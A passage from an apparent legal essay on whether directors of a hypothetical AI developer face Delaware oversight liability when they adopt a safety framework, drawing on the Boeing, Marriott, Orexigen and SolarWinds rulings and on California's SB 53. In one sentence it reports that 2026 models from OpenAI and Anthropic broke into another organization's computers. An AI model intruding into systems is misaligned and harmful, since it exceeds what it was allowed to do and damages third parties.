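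Zurn objected that the theory was too broad. If nearly every update about a manufacturing risk was a red flag, the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting would turn "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Directors would then face personal liability for doing what the duty of oversight requires.

If the stockholders had won, lawyers would have had reason to tell boards to ask for fewer and vaguer reports, a perverse incentive that Arlen analyzed in other settings. Under Zurn's ruling, directors can ask for bad news without each piece of it being used to accuse them.

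### What makes a warning a red flag

To reach this result, Zurn applied tests that Delaware judges had developed over many cases. A warning is a red flag that can support liability only if it meets all four of them:

- It reached the directors. Boeing's compliance reports mentioned letters and formal notices from the FAA, but the stockholders did not show that the directors knew what those were about.
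- It signaled illegality or serious harm to the company so clearly that the directors plainly had to act. Reports that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic described a business problem.
- The directors consciously ignored it. A slow or unsuccessful response is not enough.
- It resembled the harm that followed. Boeing's directors had heard about unapproved parts, poor control of tools and debris above an internal limit, but the stockholders did not connect any of these to the missing bolts.

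Zurn thought that the stockholders had at best found "yellow flags", meaning general risks or problems that management was already addressing.

A board deciding whether to adopt a safety framework should care most about the test of whether directors ignored a warning, because the directors control whether they meet it. What happened to one set of reports at Boeing shows how much latitude directors have. Boeing's workers stamp each manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and a wrong stamp can hide an unsafe plane. Board committees heard about incorrect stamping repeatedly in 2022 and 2023. According to the 2023 report, the problem had stayed steady since 2021, and management's efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it.

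Zurn still saw no red flag, because the same reports described managers responding by studying root causes, training staff, simplifying instructions and tracking certifications better. This reading is generous, since a demanding board would stop relying on management's plans after about two years of failed fixes. But the standard is bad faith, and directors who believe that managers are working on a problem do not act in bad faith just because the work goes badly.

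Boeing's reports came with responses to what they showed. The Clovis directors also had detailed reports, but they lost their motion to dismiss because the stockholders alleged that they did nothing about what the reports showed.

Some of those responses slowed the company down. The stockholders also claimed that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn noted that a December 2022 presentation marked staffing, quality, suppliers and factory health as yellow or red risks to the production rate, and also moved the deadlines back by months. Production targets are ordinary business decisions in any case, but the warnings' visible effect on the schedule helped the directors. An AI developer's board could similarly point to a launch that it had delayed because of a test result.

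### Wexcombe's directors respond

Suppose Wexcombe's board passes the resolution, and the chief executive releases the model without asking, as before. The head of safety sends all seven directors the same warning, but this time they meet the next morning. After two hours with the head of safety and an outside security expert, they grant a sixty-day waiver, limit how many employees can access the model's weights, set a deadline for Level 3 and ask for a weekly report. The security work runs late, so the directors extend the waiver and hire more engineers. Five months after the release, the criminal group steals the weights anyway.

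A stockholder could still show in a complaint what the directors knew and when, but could no longer cite silence in the minutes. The stockholder could argue that sixty days was too long, or that the directors should have withdrawn the model. Those are criticisms of how well the directors responded, and as Zurn notes, Delaware courts see "a vast difference" between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty. Whether the directors decided on the waiver properly would be a separate question. But a claim that they ignored a red flag would probably fail before anyone had to testify.

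The paperwork helps because these cases usually end at the motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge normally accepts the facts alleged in the complaint. But Boeing's stockholders had based their complaint on the board's own documents, so Zurn could read them and see what the complaint had left out, including management's work on the stamping problem. Blue Bell's minutes contained almost nothing about food safety, which supported an inference that the directors had heard nothing about it.

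Drawing on the first Boeing case, the law firm Weil Gotshal told boards to document their oversight in a form they can give to stockholders who demand the company's records (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Debevoise adds that 2025 amendments to Delaware's records statute have made formal board materials especially important.

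If Wexcombe's board had rejected the resolution, five of its seven directors might have learned about the model's abilities only after the theft. In that case, they would have had no earlier response to defend or rely on. They would have argued that they did not know, and the stockholder would have asked what they had done to find out.

An adopted threshold might also help directors answer a complaint like the one against Boeing. AI developers test their models constantly, and after a disaster almost any odd result can look like a warning. The directors could say that they had decided in advance which results needed their attention, and that the rest were yellow flags at most. However, a result above the threshold becomes harder to explain away.

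### How far the Boeing comparison goes

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 346 deaths in two crashes | Eight minor injuries |
| Cause | Software design and engineering | Missing bolts after a factory repair |
| Board oversight of safety | No committee, no regular reports | A committee that met at least 23 times; safety discussed at every board meeting |
| Ruling on the motion to dismiss | Denied, 2021 | Granted, 2026 |
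| Outcome for the company | $237.5 million and governance reforms | No recovery on these claims |

The two rulings allow an unusually close comparison for corporate law, because they involved the same company, judge and governing law, and aircraft from the same family. They are good evidence that a working system of board oversight can protect directors even when their company fails again in the area they were supposed to monitor.

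The Boeing case is weaker evidence about which part of the system protected the directors. Boeing had changed its structure, but its safety committee also had expert members who met often and reacted within a day of the accident. The second accident was less deadly and had a narrow cause, which made it harder to connect to general warnings about manufacturing. Courts may also have become less receptive to oversight claims. Debevoise reports that several such claims survived in the two years after *Marchand*, but that since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against a number of boards while allowing complaints with specific facts about ignored warnings to proceed.

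In the second case, the committee and its reports kept the stockholders from making the easier argument that the board had no system, so they had to argue that the directors had ignored red flags. This difference between the cases does count in favor of formal systems.

Boeing's reforms were also only partly voluntary. Larkin and colleagues point out that they came from agreements with the Justice Department and the FAA and from the stockholder settlement, as well as from the company's own initiatives. Outsiders were therefore checking on Boeing in a way that nobody would check on Wexcombe. A board that adopts a framework on its own initiative can lose interest after the second quarterly report, and it would then have Boeing's board structure without the 23 meetings.

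The dismissal also did not resolve claims in federal court that Boeing's directors misled investors about safety oversight. Those claims had already survived a motion to dismiss.

For an AI developer, the larger gap is that Zurn's opinion concerns reporting and responses. It does not describe Boeing's directors adopting a rule like Wexcombe's, which forbids releasing a product until a particular safeguard is in place. The second Boeing case therefore supports the part of Wexcombe's resolution that requires the head of safety to report to the board, but it is much less relevant to the part that makes the thresholds the board's own.

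Lawyers' advice has the same emphasis. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019), written after *Marchand*, offered food companies a checklist that included a board committee, reporting protocols, a regular schedule, and board resolutions requiring full disclosure by management. Debevoise advises boards to assign responsibility for each mission-critical risk, make sure problems reach the right level, and keep a record of what they did. Coleman and colleagues similarly advise boards to write AI oversight into a committee's charter.

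All of them write for companies and boards, and lawyers earn fees from designing these systems, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence that the systems work. Their advice fits what Strine and Zurn held. But Wexcombe's directors could follow nearly all of it by making a committee responsible for safety and requiring regular reports, while leaving the framework itself to the executives.

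## The view that the board's vote changes little

Suppose Wexcombe's directors take that middle course. They vote down the resolution but tell the head of safety to report to them every quarter, and immediately if a model crosses the biological weapons threshold. The executives still control the framework, and the chief executive can amend or waive it.

On a third view, these directors face almost the same legal risk as if they had adopted the framework. They owe the same duty of oversight and learn the same facts, and a court would still ask whether they acted in bad faith. Either way, they would be very unlikely to pay damages out of their own pockets.

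### Where the duty comes from

Directors have a duty of oversight whether or not they vote on a policy. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, find that whether a board without a reporting system is in legal trouble depends largely on how central the neglected risk was to the business and whether the company broke the law.

The plaintiff always has to show bad faith, but a judge may infer it if directors made no real effort to set up reporting on a central compliance risk. For a peripheral risk, the plaintiff needs separate evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Such evidence is scarce, because a board that never thought about a risk leaves no record of choosing to ignore it.

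Illegality has mattered at least as much. According to Bubb and Cohen, every claim about a missing reporting system that has survived a motion to dismiss involved legal compliance. SolarWinds's directors won even though cybersecurity was vital to the company and the full board had received no briefing on it. The court accepted oversight by committees that covered cybersecurity along with other responsibilities. It would have expected a system specific to cybersecurity if managing that risk had been a central legal obligation.

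Wexcombe's directors therefore need to know how much of their company's safety work the law requires. If it requires a good deal, they need dedicated reporting whether or not they adopt the framework. If it requires none, a stockholder will struggle to hold them liable either way.

A ruling about the shoe company Skechers came close to deciding when a board must have a policy. Three executives had allegedly used the company's two jets for personal travel at least 52 times in three years. A board committee asked management in 2019 to draft a policy on the jets, but management never did. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the court found no bad faith, because the problem was not so large or legally doubtful that "the only good faith response was to create a policy". The court accepted that doing nothing about graver risks could be enough to suggest bad faith.

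Wexcombe already has a policy, and nothing in the Skechers ruling suggests that the board itself has to adopt it, although a model that helps people make biological weapons is presumably a more serious risk than the overuse of jets.

### The same facts in the directors' hands

Under the middle course, all seven directors would still receive the head of safety's warning. If they ignored it, a stockholder could cite the same report and minutes that don't mention the warning. The *Clovis* ruling and the second Boeing ruling both depended on what the directors knew and what was done about it, and neither judge needed a vote adopting a safety standard to reach a result.

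Pierluigi Matera, a visiting law professor at Boston University, makes a related argument about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, for example to detect fraud or sort internal complaints (*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026). If the tool fails to flag a risk, the board may never learn of it. Matera argues that this does not change the legal standard. Directors are still liable only for bad faith, and they cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received.

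In Matera's view, the change is in how directors prove good faith. They need minutes that record real discussion, periodic checks that the system works, named people in charge of it, and a reliable way for problems to reach the board. Directors who approve a tool and never ask about it again may appear to have abandoned their job.

If the same reasoning holds for safety frameworks, the vote is one piece of evidence among many. It would help directors who followed through on the policy and count against those who did not, but what they did after the vote would matter much more.

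Matera also describes signs that the monitoring itself is failing, a kind of warning that doesn't depend on who owns the policy. If Wexcombe's tests kept finding nothing while outside researchers easily got weapons advice from its models, the directors would have reason to doubt the tests, whether or not the board had voted to adopt the policy.

The board's vote may still have a significant effect even if it changes only the proof. Bubb and Cohen point out that on a motion to dismiss, where most oversight suits are decided, a rule about what can be inferred from an omission matters nearly as much as a formal element of the claim. A document that changes that inference could therefore decide the case.

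### What leaving the policy with management does

Delaware law does not require directors to run the company themselves. Section 141(e) of its corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on experts the company chose with reasonable care. Matera stresses that the reliance must be informed. Directors who delegate a critical risk and never reconsider whether that was wise may get little protection.

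A board that has adopted its own framework can use section 141(e) too. If the head of safety reports that a model is below the threshold, the directors can rely on that finding no matter who set the threshold.

The two arrangements have different legal consequences when the finding is bad. If management owns the framework, the chief executive has authority to waive it. Directors who hear that a model over the threshold is already on sale can say that the responsible officer weighed the danger and that they trusted this judgment. If the board owns the framework and has reserved waivers to itself, the same release is a lapse, and the directors have no authorized judgment to rely on. This is the largest legal difference the vote makes, and proponents of the third view tend to overlook it.

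The difference shrinks when the warning is blunt. If the head of safety has told the directors that the security is inadequate, they would be trusting the chief executive over the officer who ran the tests. Section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance, and a judge might doubt that the directors were relying on the chief executive in good faith.

Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do, settling a point that defendants had disputed. The defendant, David Fairhurst, ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Stockholders alleged that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop and ignored warnings, including coordinated complaints from restaurant workers and a strike in ten cities. The company had disciplined him for harassment in 2018 and fired him a year later after another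 incident.

Laster reasoned that an officer must try in good faith to gather the information the job requires, deal with red flags in their area of responsibility and report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Other officers might also have to report a particularly egregious red flag outside their own area. As with directors, liability requires bad faith. The Court of Chancery repeated that requirement in December 2023, when it dismissed a claim that Segway's former president had ignored discrepancies in the company's finances.

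Wexcombe's chief executive therefore already has a legal duty to pass serious warnings to the board, and the head of safety probably has one to pass them upward. These duties achieve some of what the resolution would, without a vote, but unreliably. The head of safety could arguably satisfy the duty by telling only the chief executive, who is keenest to release the model. The middle course solves this by giving the head of safety a direct line to the directors.

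Executives who keep control of the framework also bear more of the personal risk. Delaware lets companies shield officers from damages for carelessness in some suits, but not in derivative suits. A grossly negligent chief executive could therefore owe damages in a derivative suit where an equally negligent director would not.

### How often oversight claims survive

Even a vote that doubled or halved an oversight suit's odds of success would hardly matter if such suits almost never succeeded. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022), in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, counted 21 published trial court opinions on motions to dismiss oversight claims between June 2019 and November 2022. Five claims (24 percent) survived, four in the first nine opinions and one in the next twelve. The decline may reflect better board oversight after *Marchand* rather than stricter judges.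 All five surviving complaints involved some kind of regulatory violation.

Rulings since then have gone both ways:

- **April 2023.** Claims over Walmart's role in the opioid crisis survived, although the court decided only that the stockholders had sued in time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (2023)).
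- **Late 2023 and early 2024.** The Court of Chancery dismissed four claims, including those about Walgreens, Skechers and Segway. In the same period the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen.
- **September 2025.** Claims about FDA compliance went ahead against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, as Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, reports.
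- **By December 2025.** The court had largely refused to dismiss a suit concerning Regions Financial, a bank, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims In Shareholder Derivative Action* (2025).
- **August 2026.** Boeing's directors won. The law firm Skadden took the ruling as confirmation that stockholders face a "daunting high hurdle".

The Court of Chancery also refused to dismiss claims against directors of the real estate brokerage eXp over alleged sexual assaults (Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*). Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight decision since the doctrine began and concluded in *Oversizing Caremark* that the doctrine has reshaped what boards do but has rarely made anyone liable.

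These figures show that the risk is low on average, but they don't separate boards that had formally adopted a relevant policy from boards that had not, so they support only part of the third view. The average may also understate the risk for an AI developer's directors, because most claims that survive follow an extreme event, often one in which people died, and safety frameworks are written for such events.

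### Who ends up paying

A claim that survives dismissal still rarely costs a director money. In the most thorough study, *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which an outside (non-executive) director of a public company had paid damages or legal costs that neither the company nor an insurer covered.

No public record lists the payments directors make out of their own pockets, and settlement papers often don't make clear who paid. Black and colleagues therefore searched court decisions, news reports and regulators' releases, then telephoned the people likely to know: senior lawyers at 24 firms that sue companies and 67 that defend companies or advise insurers, and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Several leads proved wrong when a second source explained that insurance had covered the payment.

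They found thirteen cases in 25 years. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Ten of the thirteen involved oversight failures, broadly defined, and most of those ten arose under securities law, part of which requires only negligence. Only one of the thirteen followed a trial.

The largest payments for failures of oversight came from directors of WorldCom and Enron, which had both collapsed in accounting scandals. Twelve WorldCom directors paid a total of $24.75 million, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million plus $1.5 million in a pensions case. The lead plaintiffs in both cases had insisted that directors pay personally, in WorldCom's case to send other boards a message. Black and colleagues, unlike many commentators, did not expect more such payments, because both companies were insolvent and the claims exceeded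 what insurance would cover, a combination they called a "perfect storm".

The study is two decades old, may have missed some payments, and does not cover executives or private companies such as Wexcombe. It also left out payments that large investors made for directors who represented them. Two of Wexcombe's directors are partners in venture funds that might well make such payments for them.

In a more recent study, *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes*, Bulan, Davis and Hingorani (2026) examined 164 settlements reached since 2019 in derivative suits that accompanied a securities class action. Only 39 of them, or 24 percent, included a payment beyond the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees, and the median payment was $9.2 million. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement is far from typical. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* describes it as Delaware's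 largest derivative settlement of an oversight case.

Bulan and colleagues record the amounts but not who paid them. The company is unlikely to have paid, since it is also the recipient, which leaves mainly the insurer. Stanford Law School's *Outside Directors' Liability* explains why directors usually don't pay from their own assets. Directors gladly accept a settlement that someone else funds, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, who are paid only if they recover something, would rather take the insurer's money now than risk a trial.

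The scale of the harm seems to matter more than any document the board approved. When the derivative settlement included money, the accompanying class action had settled for a median of $38.2 million, compared with $12.2 million when the derivative settlement included none.

Bulan and colleagues found that 93 percent of settlements also included governance reforms, and formal reporting to board committees was a common type. Directors who turn down a reporting rule today could end up agreeing to one later, in a court-approved settlement that also covers the other side's legal fees.

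### When the protection fails

Directors have three layers of financial protection, and the first two, exculpation and indemnification, leave them exposed to an oversight claim. Exculpation does not cover bad faith. Indemnification, the company's promise to reimburse its directors, covers less in derivative suits than in other cases. Aneiros and Woody explain in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* that a company typically cannot reimburse what directors pay in a derivative settlement or judgment, because it would be returning the money it had just recovered. It can generally pay their legal costs if they acted in good faith.

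Insurance is the third layer of protection, and Delaware lets a company insure its directors even against losses it could not reimburse itself. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a court has finally ruled that the misconduct occurred. That gives directors another reason to settle before judgment.

Some outside directors of Fuqua Industries had to contribute to a settlement themselves because their insurer had gone bankrupt. Stockholders had brought a derivative suit over a deal between Fuqua and a related company. Fuqua was solvent and paid the legal costs, but it could not reimburse damages.

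An AI catastrophe could recreate part of that situation. A theft or an attack that killed many people might bankrupt Wexcombe and exhaust its insurance. Whoever took charge of the bankrupt company's claims could then sue the former directors without first showing demand futility. Something similar happened at Teligent, where the plaintiff was a bankruptcy plan administrator (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025), in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*). The rate at which directors have paid personally in the past is a poor guide to that case, because very few of the companies it covers had caused harm on such a scale.

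Insurers may also narrow their cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. Not all policies have such an exclusion, but at a company that makes only AI models it could rule out nearly every important claim. Wexcombe's directors would probably protect their savings better by reading their insurance policy closely than by debating who adopts the safety policy.

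### Texas and Nevada

A company can also change the law that governs its directors by reincorporating in another state. Nevada's statute makes directors liable for damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas passed a similar rule in 2025 for listed companies and for others that opt in. It also lets some companies require stockholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3 percent, before they can bring a derivative suit.

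The board's vote would matter less under Texas's or Nevada's rule. In Delaware, a plaintiff can try to show that directors knowingly neglected their duty to monitor. In Texas or Nevada, the plaintiff would have to argue that the same neglect was intentional misconduct, or identify a law that the directors knew the company was breaking. Violating a safety framework is not obviously intentional misconduct or a breach of law.

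The comparison is hypothetical for most leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Skadden sees the Boeing ruling partly as a response to states that recruit companies by calling Delaware too hard on directors.

### The cost of being sued

Black and colleagues thought the main threats to outside directors who perform poorly were lost time, aggravation and harm to their reputations. An analysis limited to damages omits these threats.

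Even directors who win can wait years for a case to end. Boeing's second case ended at the motion-to-dismiss stage, 31 months after the door plug blew off. The Walgreens directors won in February 2024, five years after the company's settlement with the Justice Department, and the judge complained that the suit had itself imposed "years of costly litigation" on Walgreens.

Losing the motion is much worse for directors, who then have to hand over emails and answer questions under oath while the allegations stay in the news. Stockholders also know more before they sue than they once did because, as Shapira notes, courts have become more willing to give them internal company documents.

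The vote can affect legal fees and the directors' reputations even if it never affects who pays damages. Wexcombe's resolution would be among the first documents a stockholder asked for. The case could end on a motion to dismiss if the directors had followed the resolution, or go on for years if they had not, with their insurer paying for lawyers and boards that might later appoint them reading about the case in the press.

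## Is breaking the company's own policy a red flag?

If stockholders sued Wexcombe's directors for ignoring the head of safety's warning, the directors could reply that the company broke its own rule but not the law. A judge who accepted that answer might dismiss the case, even if the minutes looked bad. The view that adoption raises liability therefore depends on whether breaching a policy the directors voted for can be a red flag. Those who think the vote changes little can answer that directors must respond to illegality whoever wrote the policy, and otherwise have wide freedom.

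### Business risk and legal risk

Delaware judges distinguish a board's oversight of business risk from its oversight of compliance with positive law. Business risk covers the ways a lawful plan can go wrong, such as a bank's investments losing value, a factory having to hire inexperienced workers, or a rival launching a better product. After a loss, a judge cannot reliably tell a foolish risk from a sensible one that turned out badly. The Court of Chancery reasoned this way in 2009, when it dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. If stockholders could treat every business loss as a failure of oversight, the business judgment rule would give directors very little protection.

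Directors have no comparable freedom to break the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. In the Boeing ruling, Zurn quoted an earlier decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." That overstates how clear the law is, since many statutes require only "reasonable" precautions. But a judge can usually decide whether a company broke the law without judging whether its strategy was wise.

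Zharov (2023), in *In Search of the Caremark Junction*, explains the pattern by who benefits from an oversight suit. The money goes to the company, not to the people it hurt. Those people want the company to obey the laws that protect them whatever the cost, while stockholders want a compliance program proportionate to the risk of a disaster. The two groups' interests rarely coincide, but they can when the company faces legal liability. Zharov concludes that a successful oversight claim needs some legal liability or at least a potential breach of positive law. This describes the decided cases well but is less convincing as a reason for the rule, because stockholders can also lose a great deal when no law has been broken. For example, Wexcombe's largest customers would leave after a theft whether or not anyone had a legal claim.

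The courts have not entirely ruled out claims based on business risk. In one passage of the Boeing opinion, Zurn describes a red flag as a warning that the company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A footnote quotes a ruling about the credit bureau TransUnion, under which the risks that directors ignored "must be legal violations". A report that a lawful product launch could end in catastrophe might meet the first description but could not meet the second. Zurn did not have to choose between them, because the stockholders' claims failed under either.

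### Marriott and the card companies' standard

Marriott bought a rival hotel company, Starwood, for $13 billion in September 2016. Two years later, it discovered that hackers had had access to Starwood's reservation database since 2014, exposing the personal information of up to 500 million guests. A stockholder sued Marriott's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021).

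The directors had known of weaknesses in Starwood's security. In February 2017 Marriott's chief information officer told them that Starwood's brand standards did not require compliance with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A council founded by five card companies sets that standard, and financial institutions impose it by contract on businesses that take cards. The full board's next update on cybersecurity came a year later.

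The stockholder argued that the directors had therefore known Marriott was breaking the law. The court rejected this because no law required companies to meet the standard. It held that a company's failure to follow a non-binding industry standard is different from its directors knowingly letting it violate positive law.

The stockholder also cited the Federal Trade Commission's expectation that companies take reasonable care of customers' data. That argument failed because the complaint did not show that the directors knew what the commission required or that Marriott was falling short of it. Britain's data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million for a violation connected to the attack, but this did not help the stockholder, who had no specific facts suggesting that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation.

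*Marriott* strongly supports a director who argues that a private standard does not have the force of law. But the court had a second reason for dismissing the case. The presentation that described Starwood's weaknesses also described how management planned to address them, and consultants had given detailed recommendations. The court thought the work was probably too slow in hindsight, but did not see that as bad faith. Wexcombe's directors heard of no plan to fix the security problem and did not ask for one. Also, outsiders had written the card standard in *Marriott*, and the stockholder did not base the case on the board having adopted it.

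### A drug company's own plan

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ben Wilkin v. Michael A. Narachi, et al* (2018) came closer to addressing a company's own policy. It concerned Orexigen, the maker of the weight-loss drug Contrave. The FDA worried that Contrave might harm the heart, so it required a large trial. The agency agreed to approve the drug early if interim results, a quarter of the way through the trial, ruled out a doubling of cardiovascular risk.

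The trial would then continue for years, during which the early results had to stay confidential. If participants or researchers learned them, some might drop out or change their behavior, which would make the final results unreliable. Orexigen therefore wrote a plan limiting who could see the data, and revised it when the committee monitoring the trial said it gave too many people access.

If accurate, the early results would have made Contrave one of the most effective heart drugs in history. More than 100 people learned about them or had access to the data, and the FDA concluded that it could no longer rely on the rest of the trial. It required a new trial, at a cost of about $200 million. Orexigen also used the results to seek a patent, which made them public in March 2015. By the halfway point, the trial no longer confirmed the benefit, and Orexigen's stock fell 27 percent the day this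 came out.

A stockholder accused the directors of knowingly breaking FDA rules. The court found no law that they had broken. The FDA documents the stockholder cited were labeled as nonbinding recommendations, and violating a recommendation does not violate positive law.

That left Orexigen's own plan, which the directors argued they had no duty to follow. The stockholder asked why a company would have such a plan if it could violate the plan "for any reason or no reason at all". Many people who rely on AI companies' safety frameworks would ask the same question. The court replied in a footnote that the original plan and its revision were only internal guidance, and that the stockholder had not explained how breaking them could make the directors liable.

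The court went further in another footnote, writing that if the patent disclosures made the new trial necessary, the directors had simply faced a business decision. They could follow the plan and risk losing patent protection for a potentially lucrative drug, or depart from it and risk paying for a second trial. The stockholder had not shown that either choice was illegal, so the directors were free to choose either.

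The Orexigen ruling is the most useful Delaware decision for a director who wants to treat a safety framework as internal guidance. Orexigen had written a rule to protect the integrity of its testing, and the rule got in the way when a product looked extremely promising. AI developers can expect similar conflicts. *Clovis* also involved a drug trial, but there the law required the company to follow its protocol. Orexigen had developed its revised plan without any input from the FDA.

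The decision is a limited precedent, though. Three senior managers, not the board, had approved the plans. The stockholder expressly declined to argue a failure of oversight and instead accused the directors of intentional wrongdoing. The court therefore never considered what directors must do when they learn that employees have broken a rule the board made.

### SolarWinds and crimes by outsiders

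Hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. Stockholders sued the directors and argued that the company had violated positive law. Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The stockholders' best evidence was guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it covered what public companies must disclose about cybersecurity, not how to secure their systems. A guide published by the New York Stock Exchange was not binding either.

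Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide services online. But no law required SolarWinds to manage that risk in a particular way, whereas Blue Bell had to follow food safety laws. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, although an "extreme hypothetical" might justify it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

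According to the complaint, SolarWinds used the password "solarwinds123" from as early as 2017 until at least November 2019, when an outsider emailed its technology staff about it. The stockholders did not allege that anyone had told the directors, so the password was not evidence of bad faith by the directors. Under the resolution, Wexcombe's directors could not defend themselves by saying they didn't know about a similar problem.

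Stockholders also need to show a connection between what the board did and the harm to the company, and Glasscock was not sure that crimes by malicious outsiders are closely enough connected to the board. The *Marriott* court had similarly observed that the company was the victim of an illegal act and had not committed one.

This doubt could matter a lot for AI companies, because many of the dangers their safety frameworks cover involve someone else's crime, such as a thief stealing a model's weights or a customer using the model to make a weapon. The connection is easier to see when the company's own model breaks into another organization's computers, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Wexcombe's stockholders would have to stress that the framework's security rule was meant to stop exactly the theft that happened.

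### Boeing's internal control line

Boeing had set a limit on foreign object debris, meaning anything workers wrongly leave inside an aircraft during assembly. Debris can damage a plane, so Boeing tracked how much it found on each aircraft. Reports to the directors showed levels above the company's "internal control line". The stockholders called these reports red flags.

Zurn rejected that argument because the complaint did not connect debris to the missing bolts. The stockholders had shown at most that debris was a general safety risk. Zurn did not rule out that exceeding a company's own limit could be a red flag, and the opinion does not discuss who had set the limit.

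If a tool left inside a plane had caused a crash, the reports about debris would have been far more damaging to the directors. The stockholders would still have had to show that the directors ignored the problem. That would have been hard, because management had improved tools and inspections, and had even planted objects on aircraft to check that inspectors found them.

The connection at Wexcombe would be closer than at Boeing, because the warning was about weak security and the company's loss came from a theft. Other breaches of the same framework might be irrelevant. If the head of safety had reported only that the company was late in testing a model for an unrelated danger, that report would not have been a red flag for the theft.

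### Could the vote itself create a duty?

None of these courts had to decide what happens when directors adopt a rule, learn that the company is breaking it, and do nothing. A stockholder could argue that the directors acted in bad faith even if the company broke no statute. The Delaware Supreme Court's definition of bad faith, which Glasscock quotes, covers intentionally failing to act "in the face of a known duty to act" as well as intending to break the law.

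SolarWinds's stockholders could not show that the directors knew of such a duty regarding cybersecurity. Glasscock only assumed that the duty existed to consider the rest of the argument. Wexcombe's resolution would help a stockholder on this point. If its directors heard that a model over the threshold was on sale, they would know that only they could permit the release and that they had not done so. They would find it hard to explain why they thought nothing required their attention.

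The directors could answer that this definition refers to a legal duty, which a board cannot create by passing a resolution it could repeal the following month. A judge might also worry about discouraging boards from adopting strict rules. But the stockholder can rely on the directors' existing duty to try in good faith to oversee serious risks, without claiming that the framework is law. The framework shows that they knew this risk was serious and what they had meant to do about it.

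This is the best argument that a breach of policy can become a red flag because the board voted to adopt the policy. It goes beyond anything the Delaware courts have held, and the decisions about business risk weigh against it.

### Laws that require a company to follow its framework

California's SB 53 has made much of this argument unnecessary for the largest developers. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

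California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish a safety framework, according to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters. The word "implement" matters because a company that only had to publish a framework could ignore it. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), failure to comply with the framework is itself a violation. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

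The statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires developers of such models to have a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Stanford Law School's post on self-modifying AI points out that, for those companies, overseeing catastrophic risk is now partly a matter of obeying a statute.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework and put it into practice. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

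The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice commits to writing and implementing a safety framework, and can then use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

A signatory that ignored its framework would not automatically break the Act, but it would have trouble using that framework to prove compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Delaware judge would probably count the Act as positive law. The *Marriott* court considered a European privacy law and objected only that the directors had not knowingly allowed the company to break it.

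The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not have this effect because its commitments are voluntary. AI companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's name for all AI.) Directors who learned that their company was ignoring the accord could rely on *Marriott*, unless a statute required the same thing.

Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is voluntary too. The Stanford Law School post suggests that NIST's framework for managing AI risks can still help a court judge whether a company's oversight was reasonable, but a board that rejects one of the framework's recommendations has not broken the law.

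### Wexcombe's breach with and without the statute

In the earlier example, the Wexcombe board adopted the framework, received the head of safety's warning and moved on to the budget. We first assume that Wexcombe is too small for SB 53 to cover and that no other law requires it to follow its framework.

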